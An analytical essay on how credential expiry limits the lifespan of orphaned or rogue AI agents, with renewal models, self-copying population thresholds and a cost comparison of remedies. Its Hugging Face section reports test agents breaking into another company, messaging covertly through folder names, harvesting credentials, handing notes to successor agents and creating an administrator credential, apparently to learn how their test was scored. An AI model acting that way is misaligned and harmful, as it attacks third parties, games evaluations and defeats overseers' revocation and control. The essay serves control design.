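These lifespans start on the day someone issues the credential. If the owner leaves at a random point in a term, the agent's remaining life is half a term shorter on average. Lifespans also vary widely. With 90-day terms and p = 0.99, the average is about 25 years, but half the agents stop within 17 years.

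Cutting the term from 90 days to seven shortens the expected lifespan about 13-fold if p stays the same. But p may rise, because shorter terms push people to automate renewal. Suppose a company renews its agents' 90-day keys by hand, so an orphaned agent lasts 90 days at most. The provider then cuts the term to seven days, and the company writes a renewal program that works 99% of the time. An orphaned agent now lasts 700 days on average, almost eight times the old maximum.

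An agent that needs several things stops when any one of them fails permanently. Each dependency fails at an average rate of (1 − p)/T per day, and the sum of these rates is the agent's overall failure rate. The agent in the example below depends on a key that a program renews, a monthly card payment and a model. For the model, p is the chance that a redirect or a fallback keeps the agent running after the model is retired.

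| Dependency | T | p | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 90 days | 0.99 | 0.00011 |
| Card payment | 30 days | 0.995 | 0.00017 |
| Model | 540 days | 0.2 | 0.00148 |
| Total | | | 0.00176 |

The expected lifespan is 1/0.00176, or about 568 days. This is approximate because it treats the model's retirement as equally likely on any day. Using the fixed retirement date raises the estimate by about 7%.

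The model accounts for 84% of the total failure rate. If the key never expired, the agent would last only about 38 days longer. A seven-day key would shorten the lifespan to 325 days, and a 90-day key that only a person could renew would cap it at 90 days.

### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that every agent has the same chance at every renewal. But an agent that renewed last time will probably do so again, because it has a working renewal program. Suppose half of a group of agents on 90-day terms can never renew, while the other half succeed 99% of the time. The average chance of success is 49.5%, so the formula gives an average lifetime of 178 days, but the true average is 4,545 days.

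About half of that group stops at the first renewal, and only 1% of the remaining agents stop at each later renewal. The failure rate therefore falls with age, as it does for leaked keys, and the agents that remain are the ones best at renewing. An orphaned agent that has already run for two years is unlikely to stop soon.

Agents, or their owners, can also replace access they have lost. OpenClaw Field Notes' *Model Selection War Stories* describes how Anthropic blocked a login that one operator was using for automated requests. All of the operator's agents stopped at once, but about four hours later they were running again on Kimi, a different model.

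A person made that switch, but software could do more of the work. OpenClaw's release notes list a feature that finds current models in providers' live catalogues, which might help an agent replace a model before the provider retires it. If an agent can replace lost access with probability r, its expected lifespan becomes T / ((1 − p)(1 − r)). An agent that succeeds half the time has twice the expected lifespan of one that never does.

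The blocked login also shows that one cause can stop many agents together, which the estimate doesn't account for. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of stopping at the next renewal. The chance that all 100 stop at once is practically zero if the failures are independent, but 1% if all the agents depend on one account. The average lifespan is the same in both cases.

Providers cause such shared failures fairly often. GitHub moved the expiry of all longer-lived npm publishing tokens to the same day, 3 February 2026. Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its flat-rate subscription, and Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that the same use would now cost $25 to $50 a day. At that price, a forgotten agent with a $500 balance and equally heavy use would last 10 to 20 days.

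### Short lives and growing populations

A population of agents that copy themselves can grow even if each agent's lifespan is limited, as long as the average agent makes more than one lasting copy before it stops.

Suppose that, on average, agents last seven days and make a copy every five days. The population then gains 20% a day from copying and loses about 14% a day, so it doubles roughly every 12 days. Ten agents would become about 1,700 in 90 days on average, although hardly any agent would last longer than a month. Chance matters most at the start, when there are few agents. In this model, a single agent's line has a 71% chance of dying out, but with ten starting agents, the chance that every line dies out is 3%.

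Research on computer worms has found similar thresholds. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié modelled machines that catch an infection from their neighbours and become immune once cured. A small outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a measure of how well connected it is. If every machine has ten neighbours, the spectral radius is ten, so the cure rate must be more than ten times the rate at which an infected machine infects each neighbour. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) uses a related measure, the number of devices that one infected device would infect if none were protected.

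Agents differ from worms because each copy needs access. If an agent makes 1,000 copies that share one API key, they all lose access when the key expires. The population survives only if some copies can get new credentials, so a rule that only a person can create or renew keys limits the whole population as well as each agent. The rule wouldn't limit agents that run their own models and need no keys.

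*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. If so, expiry might end a small group but not a large one, whose members could help each other replace lost access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that organisations cap the number of agents and their cumulative spending, which limits copying directly. The paper places self-sustaining populations at the edge of what an organisation that deploys agents can control.

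### Thirteen hours at Hugging Face

An expiring credential prevents harm only if it expires before the agent has finished. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack software and had tried to isolate them from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

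OpenAI had already revoked the agents' credentials once, on 5 July, when it took Artifactory offline after their activity caused an outage, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and agents were exchanging messages again by 17:00 the next day. At about 23:00, an agent started what became the main message board, where agents wrote messages in folder names. Writing them required only the permissions for installing packages, so revoking the old credentials delayed the agents by about a day of testing.

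The attack moved quickly after that. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access across several of the company's computing clusters.

Suppose the agents had depended on one credential that they could not renew, and those 13 hours had begun at a random point in its life. The chance of it expiring during those hours would have been 0.6% for a 90-day credential, 8% for a seven-day one and 54% for a one-day one. On the same assumptions, a 90-day token would have had about a 0.02% chance of expiring during the 27-minute npm attack in May 2026.

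A one-hour credential would certainly have expired, but that might not have stopped the agents. They collected temporary credentials from the servers they had taken over, and could presumably have fetched new ones as long as they controlled those servers.

Expiry can still help when detection is slow. METR reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands there. OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but decided not to stop them. An alert on 19 July, eight days after those first commands, led OpenAI to halt the tests. Any seven-day access that the agents had on 11 July and could not renew would have expired by then. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had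 already done so.

The group also outlasted its individual agents. OpenAI gave each agent a limited budget, and the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and more budget left, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI kept launching new agents, which had a similar effect to agents copying themselves, although none did.

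A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, including all the attack coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why so many runs ended together. Activity against Hugging Face then fell considerably, partly because the agents had found little that helped them trick the scoring. The drop suggests that stopping many agents at once disrupts a group more than giving each one a short life does, though this is only one case.

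### What shorter terms cost legitimate operators

Consider a company that runs 1,000 agents with five credentials each.

| | 90-day terms | 7-day terms |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals a year | About 20,000 | About 261,000 |
| Hours a year, at five minutes each by hand | About 1,700 | About 21,700 |
| Failed renewals a year, at 0.1% | About 20 | About 261 |

Renewing by hand would take roughly one full-time employee with 90-day terms and 13 with seven-day terms. The five-minute figure is a guess, and few companies would do this much work by hand, but some providers leave renewal to the customer. When npm's changes broke some customers' builds on the build service CircleCI, its support page *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* told those who chose new tokens that they would have to track and replace them themselves.

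Automating renewal would remove most of these hours, but some renewals would still fail. If credentials lasted seven days, the company would have about five failed renewals a week, and each could stop an agent until someone fixed the problem. At two hours per repair, the company would spend about 520 hours a year on repairs, in addition to the cost of the interruptions. A shared fault could also stop hundreds of agents at once. Expired certificates have caused similar outages in phone networks.

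A renewal program works whether or not anyone still needs the agent. If an agent has five seven-day credentials and 0.1% of renewals fail, a renewal fails about once every 1,400 days. An orphaned agent stops for good at the first failure, after almost four years on average, whereas a supervised agent resumes once someone repairs it. With 90-day credentials, the estimate for an orphaned agent rises to 49 years, though something else would almost certainly stop it first.

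Making automatic renewal less reliable would be a poor way to shorten an orphaned agent's lifespan. Bringing the average down to 90 days would require renewals to fail so often that every legitimate agent also broke about every 90 days, and the company would have to make about 4,000 repairs a year.

Asking a person every 90 days whether each agent is still needed, and letting software handle the credentials, would take much less time: about 68 hours a year at one minute per agent. An orphaned agent would last at most 90 days, and about 45 on average. The person has to be asked about the agent as a whole, because confirming each of its five credentials separately would take five times as long and reveal little more.

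### Which remedies also help an unsupervised agent

Several measures would make short terms easier for legitimate operators, but some of them also keep unsupervised agents running.

| Remedy | Benefit to a legitimate operator | Effect on an orphaned agent | Effect on a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal | Removes most of the work | Keeps it running | Keeps it running until someone withdraws its permission |
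| Grace period | Allows time to fix a missed renewal | Prolongs it once, by the length of the period | Also gives it time to find a substitute |
| Read-only fallback | Keeps reports and software builds working | Lets it read but not change anything | Lets it go on collecting data |
| Registered owner who must confirm | Costs about a minute per check | Stops it | Stops it unless it can imitate the owner |
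| Longer terms for audited systems | Fewer renewals | Prolongs it unless the audit looks for an owner | May stop it if it moves or changes its program |

Automatic renewal is less of a problem if it has a limit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a system that issues five-minute tokens for a single task and limits how many times an agent can renew them. With a limit of 287 renewals, for instance, an agent could work for 24 hours. Such a limit suits long tasks that finish. But if a timer starts a new task every morning, a forgotten agent gets a new set of renewals each day.

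Grace periods are a good compromise when they are short compared with the term. A two-week grace period on a 90-day confirmation raises an orphaned agent's maximum lifespan from 90 days to 104. Without a grace period, the company above would lose about 80 agents a year that it still needed if owners missed 2% of their confirmations.

Deochake's simulation showed the same trade-off on a scale of seconds. With 10% of heartbeats lost, accepting each heartbeat for 10 seconds instead of 30 raised wrong refusals from 0.15% to 1.11%, but the shorter limit would end agents' access 20 seconds sooner after a shutdown.

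npm already treats reading more leniently than publishing. CircleCI notes that npm's 90-day limit does not apply to read-only tokens, and GitHub plans to let tokens that skip the two-factor check go on reading private packages after they lose direct publishing. Read access can still do harm, though. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mostly looking for information, and they downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

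If an agent has a registered owner, a company can ask that person about it before stopping it. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording an owner and an operator for each agent and marking it as registered, active, suspended or retired. A company could then suspend an agent whose owner had not replied, and resume it if the owner replied later. *Agent Authenticator* links each credential to a person's account and can cancel the credential when that person's login session is revoked, so an agent might stop soon after its owner left the company. However, if nobody has to confirm the owner's name, the register may list a former employee for years.

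Longer credential terms for audited systems are the hardest remedy to judge. *Condition-Bounded Credentials* (2026), a proposed internet standard, would replace the fixed expiry date with a check that an approved program is still running in an approved state, using a key that cannot leave the machine's hardware. The credential would end when those conditions no longer held. This could work well against a rogue agent that alters its program or moves to another computer. But an orphaned agent that runs as its owner left it would pass every check, so its credential might never end. An operator could prevent this by also requiring recent confirmation from the owner.
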